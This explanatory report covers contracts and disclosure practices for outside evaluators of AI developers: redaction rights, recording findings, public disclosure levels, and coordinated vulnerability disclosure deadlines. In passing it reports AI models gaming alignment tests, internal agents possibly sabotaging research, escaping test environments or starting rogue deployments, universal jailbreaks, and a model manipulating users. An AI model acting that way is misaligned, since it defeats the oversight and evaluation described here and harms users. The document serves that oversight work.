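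Redacting evidence matters even when the conclusions are published. METR reported that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made a general argument for openness six weeks earlier. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to game them. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement.

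Anthropic's concern about rivals is also partly about safety, because publishing evidence that would show competitors how to speed up their research could make the race faster. Redaction will probably do the most harm to evaluations of how quickly a company is advancing, since the same documents often contain both the evidence about risk and the trade secrets.

### Transluce's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's published terms include OpenAI's right to request redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models.

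Suppose Transluce employs the evaluator from the invented example, and the safeguard fails in 12 of 200 conversations with a model the public can already use. She puts the result in the draft, and OpenAI asks her to remove the prompts and the description of how the safeguard works. The draft would still report the failure rate. OpenAI could conceivably also argue that the failure rate is non-public information because nobody has published it. The terms that Transluce describes contain no explicit exception for its own results. If Transluce lost that argument, it could still tell readers that the restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions.

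If the same failures occur in an internal-only model, she can't publish the result, however harmless the details. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee would see it in the unredacted version, but the public would read a report about released models. The right to say that restrictions affected the conclusions may help, but Transluce mentions it in connection with redactions, and it is unclear whether it covers a finding that was never in the public draft. Transluce also doesn't say whether the ban ends if OpenAI later releases the model.

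That ban matters because a company's newest models often run internally before the public can use them, and one of them could cause harm there by sabotaging research or escaping a test environment. OpenAI may reasonably want to hide an unreleased model's abilities from competitors. A narrower clause could keep those abilities secret and still let Transluce report that it had found a serious problem in an internal model.

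Transluce has secured strong rights to describe its access. It can request more access during the pilot, subject to OpenAI's approval, and will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions and how they affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. They have yet to settle the terms, so Transluce may be negotiating them while it decides how bluntly to write about the pilot.

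### Apollo's terms and the critics

Apollo Research's terms are better than Transluce's in at least one respect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It plans two reports, and the second will cover internal deployment, which suggests it can publish at least some conclusions about models the public can't use.

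Apollo has also agreed not to publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation, meaning a statement that the company stands behind, or Apollo can establish the finding independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that someone had turned off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records or if OpenAI formally confirmed it.

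The rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of a public report, which is fair to the company, but it also gives OpenAI a veto over any account that nobody wrote down. Asking for an attestation might also expose the engineer, because OpenAI would learn that somebody had talked. As a partial remedy, if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

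In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's assessment. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the collaboration continues. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but many of the findings will probably be kept private intentionally.

Critics have focused more on access than on publication. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She values such interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.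 Access also affects publication, because even an evaluator with strong publication rights cannot report a problem it had no chance to see.

OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. But the AI Evaluator Forum has published the beginnings of one, AEF-1, which covers minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare terms across companies and see which developers allow the least. But disclosing a bad clause does not remove it, so a standard also has to give evaluators grounds to refuse a contract.

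In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend the same limit on redaction that Apollo obtained. It is a good rule, but it depends on motives, which are hard to prove because a developer can almost always find a confidential detail near an embarrassing one.

### Clauses to get in writing

The terms from this autumn suggest that an evaluator should ask for the following. No published agreement contains all of them, and an evaluator with little bargaining power may have to choose among them.

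1. The evaluator may publish her conclusions without the developer's approval. The confidentiality clause states that her own findings are not the developer's confidential information.
2. The developer may redact only material in categories that the contract lists. It gives a written reason for each cut, and the report marks where the cut was. Someone whom both sides accept settles disputes over whether a passage belongs in a category.
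3. The developer has a fixed number of days to review a draft. If it doesn't reply, the evaluator may publish.
4. An embargo ends on a calendar date, whether or not the developer has released the model or fixed the problem.
5. The evaluator may disclose that a finding exists and how serious it is, even if it concerns an internal-only model. Any ban on publishing the details ends when the developer releases that model.
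6. The evaluator may publish the terms she worked under, the access she requested and did not get, and the effect of any redactions. The developer can't redact this part.
7. If the developer publicly describes the evaluation or its results in a misleading way, the evaluator may correct it.
8. The developer may not end the evaluator's access because of an unfavourable finding, and her right to publish continues after the contract ends.
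9. A spoken finding counts as a finding.

The eighth clause is the hardest to enforce because a developer can decline to renew the contract. The clause would at least stop a developer from ending an evaluation partway through.

The definition of a finding is easy to overlook. A contract might give the evaluator a right to publish "the report" and treat everything else she learns or discusses as confidential. She would then have to keep a warning she gave on a call confidential. She could avoid this with a sentence such as: "A finding is any statement by the evaluator to the developer's staff, in speech or in writing, that a model, safeguard or practice has a safety problem." A second sentence could let her confirm a spoken finding by email within two working days and publish that email on the same terms as the report.

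Some evaluators may worry that formally recording every early suspicion would make them afraid to think aloud, so the clause could let them mark a finding as suspected and withdraw it later with a line of explanation. In the invented example, the evaluator would have written three sentences about the 12 failed conversations after the call and kept the right to publish them.

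## Writing a finding down and deciding what the public is told

Even a good contract protects a spoken finding only if someone can later show what was said. The hypothetical evaluator has told the developer by phone that a safeguard failed in 12 of 200 long conversations. She now has to write a record of the call that a stranger could check a year later. Then she and the developer have to decide how much of it to make public.

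### From a phone call to a record

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes the AI Flaw Report, a standard form for reporting problems with AI systems, based partly on the forms that software security researchers use. Whoever fills it in identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. Tags help the developer decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's output, the paper recommends also reporting how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. To save testers time, some fields are optional and others fill in automatically.

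Longpre and Appel wrote mainly with independent researchers in mind, who often don't know what to report or whom to tell. A hired evaluator knows whom to call, but her call may leave no trace. Her record should therefore also state who told whom, how sure she is, what she wants the developer to do, and what she may publish. In the invented example, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
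| Identifier | LC-07 (the seventh finding of this evaluation) |
| Date | Call on 3 March, written up the same day; launch planned for 10 March |
| Who told whom | The evaluator told the developer's head of safeguards; one engineer was also on the call |
| Model version | Release candidate 3, with the launch safeguards switched on |
| Finding | A safeguard that blocks dangerous requests sometimes fails late in long conversations |
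| Evidence | 12 failures in 200 conversations; transcripts, settings and the rule for counting a failure are in a restricted folder |
| Severity | High |
| Confidence | Medium: she has read all 12 transcripts, but nobody else has reproduced the failures |
| Action requested | Try to reproduce the failures and report back by 6 March |
| Publication status | Private for now; she proposes to publish the failure rate but not the prompts |

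She can fill in most of this after sending a short message on the day of the call:

> Thank you both for talking this afternoon. I said that the safeguard failed in 12 of 200 long conversations with release candidate 3. I have read the 12 transcripts and think the problem is real, but a fault in my test could still explain some of the failures. Could you try to reproduce it and let me know by Friday, before the launch decision? The transcripts are in the restricted folder. Please correct anything I have got wrong. I am filing this as LC-07.

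The message took her perhaps five minutes to write. In it, she asks for corrections while everyone still remembers the call, and she sticks to what she saw and what she wants. She leaves out any guess about why the developer missed the problem, because that would only start an argument.

Severity and confidence need separate entries. Severity is how much harm the problem could do if it is real. If the released model has 10,000 conversations a day like those the evaluator tested, a 6 per cent failure rate means about 600 failures a day. Confidence is how likely the problem is to be real. The developer should check a severe but doubtful finding immediately, while a minor one that everybody accepts can wait. If the evaluator combined severity and confidence into a single score, both findings might be rated "medium", and the engineers couldn't tell them apart.

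The count of failures can also mislead readers if she doesn't explain how she chose the conversations. Suppose she wrote 20 scripts and ran each 10 times, and all 12 failures came from the same two scripts. Then 2 of the 20 scripts can break the safeguard, and the true share of similar scripts that can break it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent. That range is wider than 12 failures in 200 runs would suggest.

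Corrections should go below the original entry instead of replacing it. For example, an engineer might find on 5 March that someone had switched the safeguard off in 5 of the 200 conversations, all of which had been counted as failures. That leaves 7 failures in 195 valid conversations, or 3.6 per cent, with a plausible range of about 2 to 7 per cent. A later reader who sees both figures can tell that the developer took the finding seriously enough to check it, and that the problem remained after the correction.

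Some of the evidence for a finding may be spoken. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided private evidence in documents, written answers and interviews. An interview needs a dated note like any other evidence, though the note can give the employee's role instead of their name.

Both sides should keep a copy of the record. Charnock and colleagues discuss contract rules for storing evaluators' notes, deleting them, or placing them in escrow with a neutral third party. They warn that an assessment loses credibility if the developer has too much control over these notes. A handling label, such as one of METR's six confidentiality levels, would show staff who may open the file.

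### What readers can infer from four levels of disclosure

The last field in the record, publication status, needs more options than yes or no. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, describe four levels of public disclosure for an embedded assessment: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary report or a detailed report. They assume that the developer receives the full findings in every case.

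If an evaluator publishes nothing, readers can't distinguish a model that nobody tested from one that the evaluator tested and found dangerous. The public also can't press the developer to fix anything.

A statement that a review took place gives the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. In the invented case, the public might read that an outside organisation had tested the model's safeguards in February and March. This would be true, but a hospital could easily take it as reassurance. Charnock and colleagues warn about this false sense of security.

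A summary gives the scope, the main findings, the evaluator's access, the important uncertainties and her recommendations. The hospital would learn that the safeguard is less reliable in long conversations, but probably not whether it failed in 12 of 200 conversations or 2 of 20. The evaluator and the developer may also disagree about what belongs in the summary. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that someone wants to leave out because it did no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness. A developer could argue that the 12 failures also did no harm, since they all happened in a test.

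A detailed report adds the methods, the evidence for each finding and the questions that remain open. Readers could work out the range of plausible failure rates themselves, and they might notice that two scripts caused all the failures. But the extra detail gives attackers and competitors more information to use, and it takes longer to write and check. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. That schedule is sensible for a continuous assessment, but a finding from the week before a launch could go unreported for almost three months.

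They also consider an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. What readers can infer from a bare statement of purpose and dates depends on what they expected to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 reviews find a serious problem, and developers block the reports of half of those 30 and a tenth of the other 70. The public sees 22 bare statements, 15 of which conceal a serious problem. A reader who sees one should put the chance of a serious problem at 68 per cent, up from 30 per cent. If every developer published only a bare statement, the chance would stay at 30 per cent.

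An exit clause does less damage when the parties have announced that they plan to publish a report. Without that announcement, readers have no reason to be suspicious of a bare statement.

### Publishing only that a finding exists

Another option, between the bare statement and the summary, is a notice about a single finding. For the invented example, it might read: "3 March: an outside evaluator reported a high-severity finding about a safeguard. Status: open." The notice could appear within days because nobody has to edit a report first. A hospital about to sign a contract could ask the developer what the finding was, or wait until the status changed. A regulator could also build a list of findings from the same few entries.

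A public notice that doesn't say when a flaw occurs could cause alarm without helping anyone, because readers may not know whether the problem affects them. Adding "in long conversations", for example, would make the notice more useful while giving attackers little information. If the flaw occurs in one obscure setting, however, the evaluator should name only the general area.

Counting notices would also be misleading. A developer that invites ten evaluators will probably receive more notices than one that invites none, and careless readers would conclude that the first is more dangerous. Publishing the number of reviews next to the number of findings would reduce this problem but not remove it.

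The severity rating may cause the most trouble. When it is nearly all that the public sees, a developer has a strong reason to argue for lowering it from "high" to "moderate". If the evaluator and developer disagree, the notice could give both ratings. The evaluator should probably give the developer a few days to reproduce a problem before publishing a notice. With those precautions, notices seem worthwhile for severe findings but hardly so for minor ones.

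### METR's private and public reports

METR's rights to publish have grown considerably. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

METR later published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5, with some passages redacted. Sato listed the redactions on METR's behalf in reply to a reader on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. METR had removed details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. A list like this puts almost no burden on the developer. Readers have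 to trust METR about the effect of the redactions, but they know what kind of material is missing.

For the *Frontier Risk Report* in 2026, METR moved to two formal stages, writing a private report for each company and then a public report on the industry. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

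The public report was about "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents inside these companies in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. METR published this serious finding about the industry as a whole. Companies could have information about themselves redacted or anonymised, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a customer choosing between two of the four companies would have learned little about which was safer.

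METR was unusually frank about the compromises it had made. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, without the public knowing it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it left out some interesting supporting details without saying so. It also withheld some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

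METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions, including how hard it fought redactions. Leaving out a weak claim is good editing, but readers can't check whether METR omitted a claim for that reason or to protect those relations. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what future assessments should disclose.

METR now puts a short redaction statement at the top of its reviews, and these statements are worth reading carefully. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic commented on the draft.

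The redaction statement was accurate about the review but did not cover the evidence behind it, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that nothing important was missing. The review was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that these examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

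Even so, that one disclosure was very useful. It gave people who had read only the public report a reason to trust the monitoring less, without revealing to attackers anything about how it worked. Evaluators who can't publish evidence should always try to say at least whether it is favorable or unfavorable.

Developers can also choose how much to say about what they redact from their own reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope and transparency of its redactions, and Anthropic redacted one incident in full. A reader who knows only that an incident is missing can't tell whether it was a trivial mistake or nearly a disaster. Publishing the date and a severity rating for a redacted incident would help, and would rarely expose a trade secret.

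An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least check whether the cuts were reasonable. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version that included the five redacted passages and assessed Anthropic's reasons for redacting them. Readers therefore know that someone outside the company has read the passages, though they still depend on METR's opinion of what the passages meant.

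### Whether to trust conclusions drawn from private evidence

In notes on LessWrong, Buck of Redwood Research proposed the term "evidence-laundering" for basing a report's conclusion on facts that the report does not state. He doesn't mean the term as a criticism, and he expects to replace it because its negative connotation is so strong.

On his definition, an evaluator may ask readers to believe a plain fact they can't check. If the invented evaluator writes that the safeguard failed in 12 of 200 long conversations, readers have to trust that she isn't lying, but they can decide for themselves whether 6 per cent is too high. If she writes only that "based on private tests, the safeguard is adequate", they have to trust her judgement as well.

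Buck also separates the company's secrets from the evaluator's. METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report kept Anthropic's information private. When METR or the UK AI Security Institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, they keep their own material private, presumably because published test questions would soon be useless. Buck considers the *Frontier Risk Report* only a slight case of secrecy, since it mainly withheld which company each fact came from.

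Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read a report and form their own view on hard scientific questions without having to trust the evaluators' judgement.

She also argues that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private. Researchers at these companies have told her that they read rivals' system cards and risk reports, but that these are seldom detailed enough to copy from. In her view, openness would also bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe and have much less to gain from fast progress. It would expose bad evaluators too, because a company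 will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one if evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods.

Cotra admits that full openness is impossible. METR's Hugging Face report had an appendix on its methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code.

Anthropic relies on evaluators with private access because it thinks some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. It aims for these evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and independence, so they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. This is a reasonable answer for people who would otherwise have only a company's unchecked word, but it is less satisfying for outside scientists who have the expertise and would like to see the evidence too.

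METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives some support to each side. METR had access to non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarising a survey of how its staff used its models. Private access improves checking, since someone who had seen only the summary would have struggled to catch this.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Had METR relied only on that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by later evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Reporting only that METR agreed would have been accurate but badly misleading, because it would have hidden the weakness in Anthropic's evidence.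 METR published its reasoning, so readers could see that the conclusion was sounder than Anthropic's argument for it.

Much of the disagreement depends on how settled the methods are. Counting failed conversations is fairly simple. Most competent evaluators who saw the 12 transcripts would reach a similar number, so the public loses little if the transcripts stay private. Judging whether a model is hiding its aims is much harder, and Cotra's case is strongest there because two careful experts could read the same evidence and disagree.

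Evaluators also have to decide what to assume about evidence they haven't seen. Buck points out that if they make their best guess, a developer with unusually bad results does better by hiding them. If evaluators assume the worst, developers have a reason to be open, but people with inside knowledge may dismiss the assessment. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies, initially gave Google a poor score for security because the company had disclosed so little. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by publishing both her best guess and the conclusion she would reach if the missing evidence were bad.

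Trust in a private judgement should also depend on what the evaluator would lose by delivering bad news. A reader of Buck's notes argued that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had stayed quiet about the company's fraud because Enron was too valuable a client. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but replied that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with AI developers, and that losing them would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence. Evaluators whose work consists mainly of privileged access do depend on those relationships, even if nobody pays them for the work.

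When evidence must stay private, a developer could show it to a second evaluator who has not seen the first one's conclusion. Both evaluators would then publish their verdicts. In the invented case, the second evaluator would read the 200 transcripts, apply the written rule for what counts as a failure, and report her own count. If she also found 12 failures, the public could be fairly confident in the number without seeing the prompts. If she found 4, readers would know that the rule was too vague or that one evaluator had made a mistake.

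## Setting deadlines for fixes, as software security does

The hypothetical evaluator now has a dated record of the 12 failures, but the developer could still leave the problem unfixed for a year. Software security researchers have dealt with slow companies for decades, and many now use *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell a product's maker about a flaw first and publish it after it is fixed or a deadline passes.

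### From silence to deadlines

In the early years of the internet, researchers who found a security flaw usually told the company that made the software and waited. Customers didn't know about the flaw, so the company had little reason to hurry. Some researchers lost patience and began publishing everything immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. This practice, called full disclosure, put pressure on companies and let customers protect themselves, but attackers could read the details too.

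Coordinated disclosure began as a compromise in which researchers kept quiet about flaws and the vendor chose when to publish. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, reports that Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days and published the details if they missed the deadline.

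Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws to vendors, who fixed 1,629 within its 90-day deadline and another 238 within a two-week grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 before users had a fix. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years.

These are the team's own figures, and they have no comparison group. They are good evidence that companies can usually meet a firm date, but weaker evidence that software became safer overall, because some vendors, as Project Zero acknowledges, prioritised its reports over others that had no deadline. Some of the flaws in those other reports may have been worse.

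### What a disclosure system needs

Researchers need somewhere to send a report. OpenAI, for example, publishes a short text file that lists its contact addresses, an encryption key and a link to its disclosure policy. A company should also acknowledge the reports it receives, which OpenAI (2025) aims to do within three business days. The acknowledgement can later serve as evidence of when the company knew about the problem.

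A public identifier lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each recorded flaw a number, such as CVE-2016-7613, so a hospital's IT staff can check whether an update fixes the flaw they read about. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products. It often reserves one while still working on a fix, and the entry stays private until disclosure. However, it generally doesn't reserve numbers for problems on its own servers, where most people use its models. Only the evaluator and the developer would recognise her label, LC-07.

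When a vendor doesn't reply, or a flaw affects dozens of vendors at once, a coordinator can contact the companies and arrange a common publication date. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which opened in 1988 after a self-spreading program disabled thousands of computers.

Researchers also need legal protection. In a *safe harbor*, a company promises not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules. Anthropic makes this promise to people who test its infrastructure and code, but it alone decides who has acted in good faith ("in our sole determination").

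Protection for research on AI models' behaviour has been weaker. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection. Their terms of service often prohibited safety research, so a researcher who tested a model's safeguards risked losing her account or being sued. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports safe harbors for outside evaluators. A hired evaluator, whose contract permits the testing, needs them less than someone without a contract who happens to find the same flaw in the public model.

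### A report filed on 1 March

Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, gave vendors 90 days to release a patch, so a vendor that received a report on 1 March had until 30 May. If the vendor met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published on 30 May. A vendor that could finish within 14 more days could ask for a grace period, which moved publication to 29 June.

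Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table compares the old rule with the 60-day rule for a report sent on 1 March.

| Vendor releases a patch on | Details public under the 90+30 rule | Details public under the 60-day rule |
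|---|---|---|
| 17 April (day 47) | 17 May | 30 April |
| 23 May (day 83) | 22 June | 30 April |
| 10 June (day 101, with the grace period) | 29 June | 30 April |
| No date | 30 May | 30 April |

Silvanovich explains that AI has made long periods of secrecy less useful. Attackers can use models to find the same flaws sooner, and they can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Waiting 30 days after a patch therefore gave users "a false sense of secrecy". AI has also increased the team's workload. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

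Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) made a similar change, shortening the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for all others. The change covers flaws that Anthropic reports to other organisations from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, rather than 30.

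Shorter deadlines won't add people to make the fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, and projects may fix flaws without telling Anthropic, but the gap is still large. Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws had passed its old 90-day deadline without being published, and it gave those projects another 30 days. A deadline puts much less pressure on developers if whoever set it can keep postponing it.

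### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. The team withholds technical details and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw.

Willis wanted to help companies that build on other companies' software. For example, a phone maker that uses another firm's chip can't protect its customers until it receives the chip maker's fix and adds it to its own update. The phone maker can learn from the notice that it should start asking for that fix.

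Hospitals and schools that use an AI model are in a similar position. If the notice about the invented finding included a deadline, they would know when to expect an explanation and could ask why if none appeared. A deadline suits findings whose details must stay private for a long time, because readers can follow the developer's progress without learning how to break the safeguard.

On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 open reports that were still within their deadlines, 33 of them sent to Apple. Six other reports had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of those six concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google products. Project Zero is part of Google, so its publication of these embarrassing entries is decent evidence that the list is honest.

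A notice about an AI model could be riskier than one about a phone's image software, because anyone with an account can start probing a chatbot. But the product name alone gives attackers very little, since they already assume that every model's safeguards have weaknesses.

### Silent patches and the Cyber Resilience Act

A vendor can also repair a flaw without telling anyone what the update was for. This *silent patching* protects people who install the update, but some may delay installing it because they don't know it matters. Silent patching also hides little from skilled attackers. Project Zero treats a public change to a program's source code that fixes a flaw as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if the change isn't labelled as a security fix.

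An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change a safeguard overnight, and outsiders have no source code to compare. Users get the fix without installing anything, so an unannounced fix harms them less than it would if they had to update the software themselves. But a business that relied on the safeguard for the previous six months never learns that it should check its old conversations. Other developers don't learn to look for the same weakness, and the evaluator can't tell whether her warning had any effect.

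Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report some security problems to the authorities. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance says the duty covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, it must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national computer security team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

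The Act still allows silent patching. According to TechTarget, manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that they patch before anyone exploits it. The Act would probably not cover the invented finding either, because the 12 failures happened in a test and no attacker had used the weakness. A regulator could still copy the Act's staged reports, since a developer can say within a day that something is wrong even if it needs weeks to find the cause.

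### Flaws that have no patch

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. It does so because a programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, while an AI model's tendency to flatter its users may have no known fix.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious actors could use to do concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. These include ordinary cybersecurity flaws and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce usually publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension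 and the developer is making a good-faith effort at a fix.

Behavioural flaws include deception, manipulation and harmful responses to users in distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish them and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer would make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a model manipulates lonely users, for example, publishing the finding gives attackers little help and lets customers choose a safer product, so warning the developer first might only delay publication.

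The split is sensible, but it could let a developer gain time on the worst failures by arguing that they are unsolved scientific problems. Suppose the safeguard in the example blocks requests for help with biological weapons. If the developer can repair it, the failure is probably a security vulnerability with a 60-day limit. If nobody knows how to repair it, the failure doesn't meet Transluce's definition, and publication becomes a matter of judgement.

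Developers can often reduce a risk before they can remove its cause. The invented developer could limit the length of conversations until it had improved the safeguard. Silvanovich likewise encourages vendors to plan for emergencies in which they have no patch, and suggests temporarily disabling part of a program as one option. Since a complete repair may be impossible, a deadline for AI flaws should require the developer to reduce the risk or explain publicly why it hasn't.

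### Severity, shared flaws and retraining

Companies often disagree with researchers about how serious a flaw is. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally defers to the software's maintainers, so a maintainer who rates a flaw moderate gets 45 days instead of 30. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero can use this rule because it reports only substantial flaws. AI evaluators report more doubtful findings, but a single deadline would at least give developers no reason to dispute the severity rating.

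A flaw in one company's model may also exist in another's. If two of the evaluator's scripts break this developer's safeguard, they may also break a competitor's, but her confidentiality clause could forbid her from warning that company. Transluce reserves the right to tell other developers about security vulnerabilities that it thinks may also affect their models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and ways of reducing them.

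Longpre and Appel propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the period before publication and handle requests to extend it.

Project Zero normally refuses to share unpublished reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who is included. An AI coordination centre would therefore probably work best if it told only the companies that could fix the flaw and gave them all the same deadline.

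A single deadline isn't enough, because retraining can bring back a flaw that the developer has already fixed. A developer might repair the safeguard in April and release a new version of the model in July in which it fails again, although nobody intended to change it. Old software bugs also return, but training can change many behaviours at once, and engineers can't read through a model's weights to find what broke. If a flaw returns, the developer shouldn't get another 60 days of secrecy, since it already knows what to look for.

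### What developers ask of others

OpenAI has separate policies for flaws that outsiders find in its products and flaws that it finds in other companies' software. Under the first, OpenAI asks researchers not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix. It will agree on a publication date once it has a fix or has reduced the risk enough. The policy sets no deadline, so the longer a fix takes, the longer researchers are asked to wait before publishing.

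OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it reports a flaw. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that it usually waits for the vendor's consent to publish, but may go ahead without it if the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. OpenAI may also go to bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The policy sets no strict timetable for publication. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that its models will probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix. Project Zero and Anthropic saw the same growth in AI-discovered flaws a year later and shortened their deadlines.

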